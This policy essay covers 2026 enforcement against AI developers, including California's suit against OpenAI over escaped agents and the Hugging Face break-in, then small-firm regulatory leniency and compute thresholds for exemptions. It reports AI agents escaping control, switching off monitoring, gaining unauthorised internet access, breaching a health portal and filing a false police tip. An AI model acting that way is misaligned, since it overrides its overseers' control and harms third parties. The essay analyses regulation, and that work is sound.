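Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that in February a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The claim might have led to a first case under that law, but the state's big case came nine months later and had a different legal basis.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the subpoena as an attempt to compel more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November,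 less than seven weeks later.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

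In the complaint, Bonta also makes an unusually direct claim about safety culture, blaming the attack on a company culture that puts growth and fast development of new models ahead of safety. No law makes such a culture an offence, so the state uses it to explain the alleged violations. If the case goes to trial, the state may try to prove the claim with internal messages and engineers' sworn testimony, which would show more of OpenAI's culture than its published policies do.

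The lawsuit does not appear to rely on SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, summarises the whole complaint and lists no claim under SB 53. The absence of such a claim is a little surprising, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety, and SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published safety framework or misleading the public about its risks. But OpenAI's internal policies may differ from its published framework, and the older laws, unlike SB 53, allow a court to order the company to change how it works.

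That order matters more than the fine. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each misled customer, the total for 100,000 customers would be $500 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, repay money it obtained improperly and end the nuisance.

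Vinyas finds the requested order "somewhat underspecified". Other states suing OpenAI have asked for more specific measures, from the disclosure of incidents to a halt on new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. Bonta says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the vagueness is understandable, because an official who can't see how a company tests its models can hardly write precise instructions for testing them. A reader's reply to Vinyas adds that the case will probably move too slowly to matter unless the state seeks a temporary order.

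OpenAI disputes that it has been evasive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, and promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic's break-ins support his claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. But that doesn't explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27, and Boone quotes no explanation from OpenAI. Some of the other incidents may have been too minor to publish, which the state could check if it had the full list.

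SB 53 sets out no steps before a lawsuit, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added his own. He investigated OpenAI, demanded information and then sued, partly because of how the company had allegedly responded to the demand. Other developers have probably noticed that refusing to give details seems to bring a lawsuit sooner.

They may also have noticed that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. It cites the company's report that agents inside the company could switch off its monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Regulators want this kind of disclosure, but a company lawyer could reasonably conclude from the complaint that publishing less is safer. Bonta could reduce this danger by stating publicly that prompt and complete disclosure will count in a company's favour, and by centring the case on the incidents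 OpenAI allegedly withheld.

### Washington starts at the top

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. The department started at the top of the enforcement pyramid. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, nevertheless concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

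The episode showed that a government can use its existing powers to remove a leading company's best models, and that the company will comply. This makes any threat of withdrawal in a later dispute more credible. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol, at the government's request, which shows that officials could influence a release without issuing an order.

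The action has weaknesses as a way to improve safety culture. An export control is not a penalty for breaking a safety rule, and a developer can learn little from it about what to do differently. Companies need to know what triggers a withdrawal and what ends one before they can adjust, but in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were still declining to describe how the testing framework worked.

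Losing two models for 19 days also did not lead Anthropic to secure its tests in time. In July, after the models had returned, another Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website during testing or internal use. This is weak evidence against the withdrawal, which may have had nothing to do with how Anthropic ran its tests. But it suggests that a severe sanction over one matter does not necessarily make a company check everything else.

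Duball mentions reports on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. At the same time, companies were starting to adopt President Trump's safety framework, which relies on self-regulation.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused training twice. Axios reported the first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, and OpenAI described the second in its November paper *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic announced its main change in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. The table shows these steps alongside the surrounding events.

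| Date in 2026 | Change | Events around that time | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses rewards | Hugging Face break-in and heavy publicity; EU powers in force but not yet used | Part of a wider revision of its safety rules |
| 26 August | OpenAI reports on the break-in, and promises better-isolated tests, less internet access and more monitoring | First EU requests two days earlier | Experimental models had bypassed its controls |
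| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A new incident; California announces its investigation the same month | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| By 16 October | OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents | California's subpoena on 30 September; EU requests | An effort to understand and address misaligned behaviour |
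| 9 October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in all internal evaluations | Its own review of incidents; EU requests in the same month | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| November | OpenAI introduces safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release | California's subpoena and lawsuit; expected EU investigations | Managing the risks of its most capable models |

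OpenAI's first pause came before any regulator had publicly taken a formal step over the break-in. The second followed another failure, which OpenAI gave as the reason. Anthropic also cited what Claude had done, although it called the impact minimal. Both companies therefore attributed their changes to incidents. A company would prefer that explanation because it makes the company look responsible, and because admitting that officials had forced the change might be awkward in court.

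Each technical repair addressed a specific fault, just as the plant at Jarratt corrected its violations one at a time. After agents misused internet access, both companies restricted it, and OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without a live connection. OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These repairs are useful, but a company could make them without changing how it weighs safety against speed.

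On 26 August OpenAI promised tighter control of internet access, and 25 days later it paused its most valuable work because a research model had got online anyway. It seems fair to call this a recurring violation, but also fair to say that OpenAI noticed a fairly limited failure and halted valuable training, which is what the nuclear safety report INSAG-4 encourages people to do when something unforeseen happens. Huxiu's article cites safety experts who found that an OpenAI team had seen unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the company became quicker to stop between May and September.

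The requirement for safety cases could have a more lasting effect, because developers must now argue that a model is safe before it moves to wider use. Previously, an objector might have had to argue that it was dangerous. Whether the burden of proof shifts in practice depends on how often reviewers reject a case. If OpenAI published the number of cases that reviewers had sent back, outsiders could begin to tell whether the review is a real check or a formality.

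### Three dismissals

On 9 October, nine days after the subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports both accounts.

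The disagreement is partly about METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI could still have had a legitimate complaint, because companies have to protect some information even from outsiders they work with, and a researcher who is sincere about safety can still break a reasonable rule. Outsiders cannot judge which account is closer to the truth without the investigation's findings.

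In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Engineers who see safety researchers lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may become more careful about such contact, even if they believe the company's explanation. The US nuclear regulator would treat this as a reason to look into the work environment and could send a public letter about the chilling effect, but no AI regulator has an equivalent procedure.

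SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably not have helped much, because it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's legislature could extend it to reports to independent evaluators the developer has engaged. These evaluators are often the first outsiders to hear about a problem, and they rely on staff to speak frankly.

No public evidence establishes that the subpoena led OpenAI to tighten its control over information, though the timing raises the suspicion. OpenAI's investigation must have started before 9 October, and may well have started before the subpoena arrived. Still, regulators that open a case should expect the company's lawyers to become more cautious about who talks to whom, and should tell staff early how to contact the regulator safely.

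### Has anyone measured the culture?

Most of the available measures of safety culture concern documents. The 2025 ratings of companies' safety policies came out before these events, and repeating the ratings would show whether the policies had improved. No developer appears to have published an anonymous staff survey covering the months before and after the incidents, of the kind the European Code of Practice mentions. The AI Office's whistleblower channel could eventually provide figures too, but they would be as ambiguous as the allegation counts from nuclear plants.

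One indirect measure available now is candour, roughly the share of known incidents that a company makes public. By California's figures, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third. Its published total seems to have risen after the subpoena, from 19 in mid-October to 27 by the time of the lawsuit, although the two counts may use different definitions.

Another measure is how long a company takes to tell the people affected. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip of July, a delay the police called "unacceptable". These delays combine slow detection with slow reporting, so a regulator would need to ask when the company discovered each incident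 and when it reported it. A shorter gap between those dates over the next year would be better evidence of a changed habit than a new policy document.

Public statements by staff are harder to interpret. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Some of them still worked there, which suggests that staff felt able to speak, but the warning also suggests that they did not think the company was managing the danger well enough. Because the signers chose to sign, we can't infer from the statement what the typical engineer thinks.

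### How much credit can regulators take?

The attorney general's investigation fairly clearly led OpenAI to disclose information it had not volunteered. The company gave the state a figure of more than 80 incidents, while months of publicity had produced a much smaller public total. This changed what OpenAI told the authorities, but the state complained that it had to fight for the rest of the information, which hardly suggests a new attitude.

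California sued OpenAI but, as far as is publicly known, did not pursue Anthropic. Both companies cut off live internet access after their agents misused it. This is weak evidence that the incidents would have led OpenAI to make this technical change even without the lawsuit. But both companies also faced questions from Brussels, a possible federal inquiry, angry victims and heavy press coverage, and they could copy each other's solutions, so comparing them can't show which of these causes led to the change.

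The order of events can also mislead. OpenAI paused some of its training in August before the EU had sent a single request, but it was public knowledge that the Commission's powers had begun on 2 August and that Washington had removed two of Anthropic's models in June. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, severe sanctions have most of their effect before anyone uses them. If the theory is right, the August pause was partly due to regulators who had not yet acted, though a timeline can't show how much they contributed.

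Most plausibly, incidents prompted the repairs, publicity made them urgent, and regulators increased disclosure. The dismissals may have weakened safety culture at the same time. It is unknown whether engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic are more willing to stop a launch now than they were in June. The Commission could help to find out. If it opens formal proceedings in December or January, independent researchers have only a few weeks left to interview employees at both companies before the proceedings change what staff are prepared to say.

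## What happens when small firms are treated more gently?

Most regulated firms are far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, which can pay for lawyers, auditors and fines. Officials have long gone easier on these smaller firms, partly because safety costs them more per unit sold. Ollinger and Moore (2009) explain in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* that a large meat plant can spread the cost of a microbiology laboratory over much more meat than a small one can. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, a survey report from the USDA Economic Research Service, found that small plants had much higher average costs than giant ones. Its researchers expected this to make it harder for small plants to survive in commodity markets.

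Small firms are also less likely to know what the law requires. In *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses*, Fairman and Yapp (2005) studied small British food businesses and found that owners tended to see compliance as doing whatever the inspector had last told them to do. Such an owner may sincerely believe the kitchen complies until someone says otherwise, and isn't weighing the cost of compliance against an expected fine.

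A fine that a large company would barely notice can close a small one, hurting its workers and customers as well as its owner. The highest US fine for a repeated workplace safety violation is $165,514 (OSHA, 2026), or more than $8,000 per employee at a firm of 20. According to EPA, a 1996 law requires federal agencies that regulate small businesses to have a policy for reducing those businesses' penalties and, where appropriate, waiving them.

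### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Small firms can also have less reason to be careful, because a firm can't lose more than it owns (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs a plant that could explode and do $100 million of damage. Spending $100,000 a year on maintenance would cut the annual chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%, preventing an expected $1 million of damage a year, ten times what it costs. But the firm can lose only $1 million of the $100 million, so the maintenance saves it just $10,000 a year in expected losses, and it skips the work.

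In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take, x, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, q(x). If an accident causes a loss L, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + q(x) × L

A firm that cares only about its expected costs and has assets y, smaller than L, instead minimises

x + q(x) × y

A judgment-proof firm, meaning one that could cause more harm than it can pay for, takes less care the fewer assets it has, and below some level it takes none. It may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Such a firm need not be small in the ordinary sense. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

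The problem is milder if a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing for an accident. Maintenance would then remove the whole 2% risk of losing everything, and a firm would pay for it once it had about $5 million to lose, rather than about $10 million.

A regulator can do better still by penalising the missing maintenance before an explosion. Suppose an inspector has a one in five chance of visiting each year and the fine is $500,000, which the firm has enough assets to pay. The expected fine is then $100,000, the same as the cost of the maintenance. With a 70% discount for small firms, the expected fine would be $30,000 and the firm would skip the work again. Inspections and fines that firms can afford are therefore especially useful against firms that liability can't deter, but small firms are most often excused from them.

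Shavell includes direct safety regulation among the remedies, but points out that it works only as well as the regulator's rules. Another remedy is compulsory liability insurance. If the insurer can check the maintenance, it can charge careful firms less. If it can't, the firm may take even less care than it would uninsured, because the insurer pays for the damage. A legislature could also require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude firms that can afford the expected harm but not the worst case. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that both requirements can keep out firms with few assets.

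### Exempt until an outbreak

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 includes a "qualified exemption" for small producers, known as the Tester-Hagan amendment after the two senators who obtained it. It was a late concession, and according to Food Safety News' *More food producers exempt from FSMA under Tester-Hagan* (2018), Congress would have been far less likely to pass the act without it.

A farm qualifies for the exemption if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and more than half of those sales are to "qualified end-users". AFDO's *Handout 16 Not Covered Activities* (2021) defines these as consumers, and restaurants or food shops in the same state or within 275 miles. The sales limit is now $686,476, according to FDA's *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs*, and farms that sell less than about $34,000 of produce a year are not covered by the produce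 rules at all. The dollar limit has only kept pace with prices, though Food Safety News calls the exemption a loophole that keeps growing.

According to the Nebraska Department of Agriculture, an exempt farm must still keep certain records and give its name and address on the label or where the food is sold. These rules give local customers some power to punish a careless farm and should help health officials trace an outbreak. A farm with small sales also can't make very many people sick.

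FDA can withdraw the exemption if investigators directly link an active outbreak to the farm. It can also do so if conduct or conditions at the farm make withdrawal necessary to protect the public and prevent or limit an outbreak. eCFR's *Withdrawal of Qualified Exemption* sets out the procedure:

- FDA notifies the farm in writing, gives it 15 days to respond and considers what it has done about the problem.
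- If FDA then orders withdrawal, the farm has 120 days to comply with the ordinary rules, or longer if FDA agrees.
- The farm can appeal within 15 days, but an appeal does not normally delay enforcement.
- A farm that shows it has resolved the problem can get the exemption back. FDA also restores an exemption that it withdrew only because of an outbreak if the outbreak turns out not to be linked to the farm.

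More than four months could therefore pass between FDA's first letter and the day the farm has to follow the same rules as a larger one. In the meantime, FDA could still use its other enforcement powers.

A farm that has lost its exemption can regain it, much as a firm can leave Harrington's watched group, and this gives the farm a good reason to make repairs. The process for withdrawing the exemption is less reliable, because an outbreak reveals the problem only after people have fallen ill, and FDA can act on dangerous conditions only if someone has seen them. Exempt farms have fewer rules for an inspector to check, so fewer people are likely to look for such conditions.

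### Waivers for firms that confess

The EPA's Small Business Compliance Policy covers firms with 100 or fewer employees. A firm that discovers its own violation has 21 days to report it in writing. If it does so and meets the other conditions, the agency waives the entire punitive part of the penalty. As under its general Audit Policy, the agency may still collect what the firm saved by not complying, but only if the amount is significant.

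According to the law firm McGrath North's *EPA's Small Business Compliance Policy*, a small firm gets up to 180 days to correct the violation, though it must submit a written schedule if it needs more than 90. The Audit Policy normally allows 60 days. EPA's *SBREFA Enforcement Programs*, a page archived in 2008, reports that every small business that had qualified had received a complete waiver.

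This leniency is fairly well designed, because a firm must come forward before the agency starts an enforcement action. But EPA (2020) says its ordinary penalty policies also take account of a firm's size and ability to pay. The more those policies reduce fines for small firms that are caught, the less a small firm gains by coming forward.

### Discounts for being small

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reduces fines for small firms even when its own inspectors discover the violation. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, firms with up to 25 employees normally get 70% off, those with 26 to 100 get 30% off, and those with 101 to 250 get 10% off. Before July 2025, firms with 11 to 25 employees got 60% off, so the change cut their fines by a quarter.

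OSHA also raised its discount for a good safety history from 10% to 20%. Firms qualify if inspectors have found no serious violations in the past five years, or even if no inspector has ever visited them.

Suppose an OSHA inspector visits a firm for the first time and finds a hazard with a high probability of killing someone. The table compares what two firms would be fined for this violation, and what each would pay if OSHA later caught it repeating the violation. It leaves out a 20% surcharge that OSHA can add because of the earlier violation.

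| | 20 employees | 300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | $3,972 ($199 per employee) | $13,240 ($44 per employee) |
| First repeat | $9,930 ($497 per employee) | $82,750 ($276 per employee) |
| Second repeat | $24,825 ($1,241 per employee) | $165,500 ($552 per employee) |

The small firm pays more per employee at every step, so the discount isn't obviously too generous. But its fine rises about sixfold from the first violation to the second repeat, while the large firm's rises more than twelvefold, because the manual sets lower multipliers for repeat violations at firms with 250 or fewer employees. Blundell and colleagues found that escalation mattered most for the polluters that were slowest to clean up. If the same is true of small employers, OSHA may be making a bigger mistake by escalating gently than by starting with a low fine.

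The discount for deliberate serious violations is harder to defend. A firm with 20 or fewer employees can get 80% off, subject to a minimum fine of $11,823. According to the manual, these discounts are meant to limit the impact of large penalties on small employers. Ignorance of the rules can't be the reason, since a wilful violator generally knows what it is doing.

OSHA's local directors can refuse the discounts when, for example, a violation is related to a death or the firm has ignored earlier citations. That protects against some of the worst outcomes, but only if officials use their discretion, and nobody did at Jarratt.

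*US Department of Labor updates penalty guidelines to support small businesses* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025) argues that lower penalties make it easier for small businesses to invest in compliance, but OSHA does not require firms to spend the savings on safety. A separate 15% discount does depend on repairs, which a firm must normally finish within five days. This discount does not apply to the gravest hazards or to wilful or repeated violations.

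### Are small firms less safe?

The economists Ollinger (US Department of Agriculture) and Moore (Washington State University) compared salmonella test results, mostly from 2000, at slaughterhouses and ground beef plants. Larger cattle, hog and chicken slaughterhouses had a lower share of positive samples than smaller ones, after allowing for differences in equipment, contracts and compliance with hygiene rules. A plant that slaughtered a million more hogs a year had a share about 2.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 7%. The evidence was weaker for chicken than for cattle and hogs, and size made no detectable difference for ground beef.

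Larger plants also tended to do more than the rules required, for example by investing in extra equipment or accepting stricter standards from a customer. At the fifteen plants that took none of the extra measures Ollinger and Moore counted, an average of 14.6% of samples tested positive, compared with 6.4% at plants that took one. But fifteen is a small number of plants, and the eight of them that made ground beef had a rate of just 2%.

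Government process rules accounted for at least half of salmonella control at about a quarter of plants, and for all of it at some. Small plants take fewer voluntary measures, which suggests that they are common in this group. If so, exempting those small plants would remove at least half of their salmonella control. A large plant that supplies a demanding restaurant chain might control salmonella about as well without the rules.

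Other research weakly supports the same conclusion. *Analysis of Salmonella Control Performance* (Muth, Fahimi and Karns, 2009) examined whether plants had exceeded half the permitted level of salmonella. Larger pork plants were less likely to have done so, though the result was only marginally significant. The paper's summary reports no effect of size among 153 chicken plants, where older buildings and more recorded violations were associated with worse results. Ollinger, Muth and colleagues found that larger plants use more food safety technology, which is a reason to expect cleaner meat but not proof of it.

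Ollinger and Moore's survey was not nationally representative and left out shops and wholesalers that grind meat, many of which are presumably small. All the plants in these studies were also under federal inspection, so the comparisons can't show how small plants would behave without it.

Very small American employers report fewer injuries per worker than medium-sized ones, but many don't have to keep routine injury records. Deaths are harder to miss, and *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) found higher death rates at smaller workplaces. Small employers also do different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that leniency caused the deaths.

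To judge where most of the harm occurs, officials need to know how many exempt firms there are and how much they sell, as well as the risk per worker or per pound of food. Suppose small farms sell 5% of a food and their produce is twice as likely as other farms' to make someone ill. They would then cause about 10% of the illness, and each farm would cause very little of it, so a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably begin with the large farms. If small farms sold 40% of the food instead, they would cause 57% of the illness, and exempting them would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

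Regulators often don't know how gentler treatment affects small firms. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, collected no data on the size of the businesses it oversees, so it relied on expert opinion to estimate that up to a million might be small or medium-sized. It also found relatively little research on what makes such firms comply.

### Deaths nobody investigates

Some exemptions prevent anyone from finding out whether the exemptions themselves are safe. Since 1976, Congress has barred OSHA from spending money to enforce its rules on farms with 10 or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp, according to Ohio State University. OSHA says a separate restriction exempts firms with 10 or fewer employees from routine safety inspections if their industry has a below-average injury rate. The agency can enforce its rules against these firms only in certain exceptional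 cases. Hawaii reissued the directive on these limits in April 2026 as HIOSH's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026).

Investigate Midwest's *OSHA's hands tied when workers are killed on small farms* (2018) cites federal data showing that 333 employees died in accidents between 2011 and 2016 on farms with 10 or fewer employees. OSHA would not have followed up on any of them, though a few states may have. The news organisation FairWarning identified 63 uninvestigated deaths on small farms between 2013 and mid-2018. Most appeared in an OSHA database with a short note that the farm was exempt.

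We can't tell how many of these deaths an inspection would have prevented. An investigation might have shown that a machine lacked a guard, or that the worker had made a mistake no rule could have prevented. Without investigations, neighbouring farms can't learn from the accidents, and Congress doesn't find out how much harm its exemption does.

According to ProPublica, worker advocates in New York and Vermont no longer call OSHA about deaths and injuries on small dairy farms, because the agency so often says it can't investigate. OSHA therefore receives even less information about these farms. California's inspectors investigate deaths and injuries on farms of any size. Researchers could compare small farms in California with similar ones elsewhere, though differences in crops, climate and other state laws would make the comparison imperfect.

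### Discounts, advice or simpler rules?

None of this research tests whether lower fines make small firms safer. Defenders of lower fines argue plausibly that a firm with more money left can spend more on repairs, but the deterrence condition predicts that some firms will comply less. OSHA's 2025 change could help test this, because it increased the size discount for firms with 11 to 25 employees and left it the same for those with 26 to 100. If violations and injuries now rise in the first group compared with the second, the lower fines are a likely cause. Researchers should compare results from randomly chosen inspections, because the firms' own reports may change for other reasons.

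The case for advice is stronger, at least when an official gives it in person. The owners Fairman and Yapp studied were waiting for an inspector to tell them what to do, so a clear explanation could fix violations that no fine would deter. In Telle's Norwegian experiment, an official's visit improved a firm's compliance the next year more than a self-audit did, though fear of a second visit may explain some of that effect. Tompa and colleagues found little sign that workplace inspections without penalties reduce injuries. Advice therefore probably works best when the firm didn't know the rule and expects the adviser to come back.

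Free advice without inspection is less well tested. EPA (2025) points small businesses to state programmes that offer workshops, training and site visits. These programmes reach the firms that ask for help, which may already be the more careful ones. Attendance figures can't show whether a workshop reduced pollution.

The evidence for simpler rules is mostly indirect. If owners rely on an inspector's instructions, a short list of specific tasks should suit them better than a general duty to identify and control their own hazards. Ollinger and Moore found less salmonella at cattle and hog plants where inspectors had recorded no failures in basic cleaning tasks, though not at ground beef or chicken plants. This suggests that some simple tasks are worth requiring, but it doesn't show that simplified rules would protect people as well as the full rules.

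On this evidence, a regulator should cut a small firm's paperwork before it cuts inspections, and explain the rules in person before it discounts fines. It could still forgive a first violation that the owner clearly did not know about. For repeat violations, it could keep fines affordable but raise them as steeply as it would for a large firm. No agency could afford to visit every small farm each year, but inspecting even a small random sample would show whether exempt firms were more dangerous than the rest.

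The food exemption also relies on a rough link between a farm's sales and the number of people it can hurt. A regulator can't assume the same link for a chemical plant that has few customers but stores a lot of toxic chemicals, or for a small AI developer whose model anyone can download.

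## Do exemptions for small AI developers leave a safety gap as open models improve?

American states have exempted small AI developers from most safety duties, and the EU has relaxed some duties for open-source models. But a small AI developer could harm more people than a small farm could, because a company with ten employees can publish a model that millions of people download.

For now, exemptions for small developers probably leave a smaller safety gap than lenient treatment of open-weight models does, because the best open-weight models come from developers that can afford very large training runs. That could change as building a dangerous model takes less computation.

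### Who gets relief, and from what

The table lists the main reliefs as of December 2026.

| Where | Who gets relief | Relief | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Developers that have never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Exempt from the frontier developer duties | Other laws only |
| California and New York | Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less | No safety framework or summaries of risk assessments; the main penalty section does not cover them | Basic transparency report, honest statements about catastrophic risk, incident reports; whistleblower protection in California |
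| EU | Providers of general-purpose models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer | No presumption of systemic risk | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training data summary |
| EU | Providers of open-source models without systemic risk | No technical documentation, and no information for companies that build on the model | Copyright policy, training data summary |
| EU | Companies that modify a model using no more than a third of its original training computation | Do not count as model providers | Rules for any AI system they build |
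| EU | Small companies and "small mid-caps" | Lower maximum fines for violations involving AI systems | Ordinary maximum fines for violations involving general-purpose models |
| US federal government | Developers of open-weight models | Reportedly outside the voluntary testing framework | Other laws only |

The two states use the same thresholds. A small frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the report has to include almost nothing about safety. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Only a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them.

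A small frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as a large one, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But neither state's main penalty section applies if it doesn't. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists New York's penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers, while the bill published by the New York State Senate names only large ones.

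California's attorney general might get around this with the Unfair Competition Law, which he is already using against OpenAI. An employee of a small Californian developer can also sue over retaliation. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a broad power that California's agency lacks.

Probably few companies belong to this middle group, since training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Those that do may be rich, because an AI start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. It would then count as small even though it could easily afford a safety framework. Large developers don't face heavy duties either. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill the governor had vetoed.

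The European Union's *AI Act* sets a threshold one-tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

The open-source exemption is narrower than its name suggests. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, to qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, make no money from it, and publish its architecture, parameters and usage information. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

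An open-weight model may fail these conditions. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that requires some high-revenue companies to sign a separate agreement before reselling the model as a service, according to *Open weights, open questions* from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. That restriction might disqualify K3 even if the model posed no systemic risk.

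The EU's lower fines for small companies don't cover developers of general-purpose models. Article 99, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, caps a small company's fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this cap to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small business, except in fines for prohibited practices. But the European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, which has no lower cap for small firms in the Commission's current published text.

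Suppose a start-up has an annual turnover of €10 million. If it breaks one of the ordinary duties for AI systems, the maximum fine is €300,000. If it breaks a duty for general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million. The fine must be proportionate, so the Commission would presumably impose much less.

The US federal framework is officially voluntary and lets developers give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before release. In early August 2026, the administration told leading AI companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models, according to *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the researcher Burak Oktenli. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers the framework voluntary in name only, because a company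 that refuses to cooperate might face export controls. If so, the exclusion spares open-weight developers a real burden. The government has released too little about the framework for outsiders to check its exact terms.

### Small is not the same as open

Some leading open-weight developers are among the richest companies in the world. Meta, for example, plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to MacCarthy. Moonshot calls itself a start-up, but its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so few people could run it on their own computers.

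A revenue threshold helps start-ups whether or not they publish their weights, while the federal exclusion helps Meta and start-ups equally. California and New York give open-weight models no special treatment. Both define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. If Meta trains a model above the threshold and publishes it, Meta has all the duties of a large developer.

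The two kinds of relief therefore need different remedies. Abolishing California's revenue threshold would not change Meta's duties, and if Washington started testing open-weight models, a start-up selling access to a closed model would still have only the basic duties under California law.

### How long does a compute threshold last?

Suppose a developer first builds a model with a dangerous capability, such as planning and carrying out a major cyberattack, using C operations. Better training methods then cut the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of g each year, so after t years it takes C / g^t operations. That amount falls to the legal threshold T after

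t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

If C is 10^27, T is 10^26 and g is 3, this takes 2.1 years. After that, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer in California or New York. The value of g is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, so the table shows several.

| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | Years until a 10^27 capability falls below 10^26 (California, New York) | Years until it falls below 10^25 (EU) |
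|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
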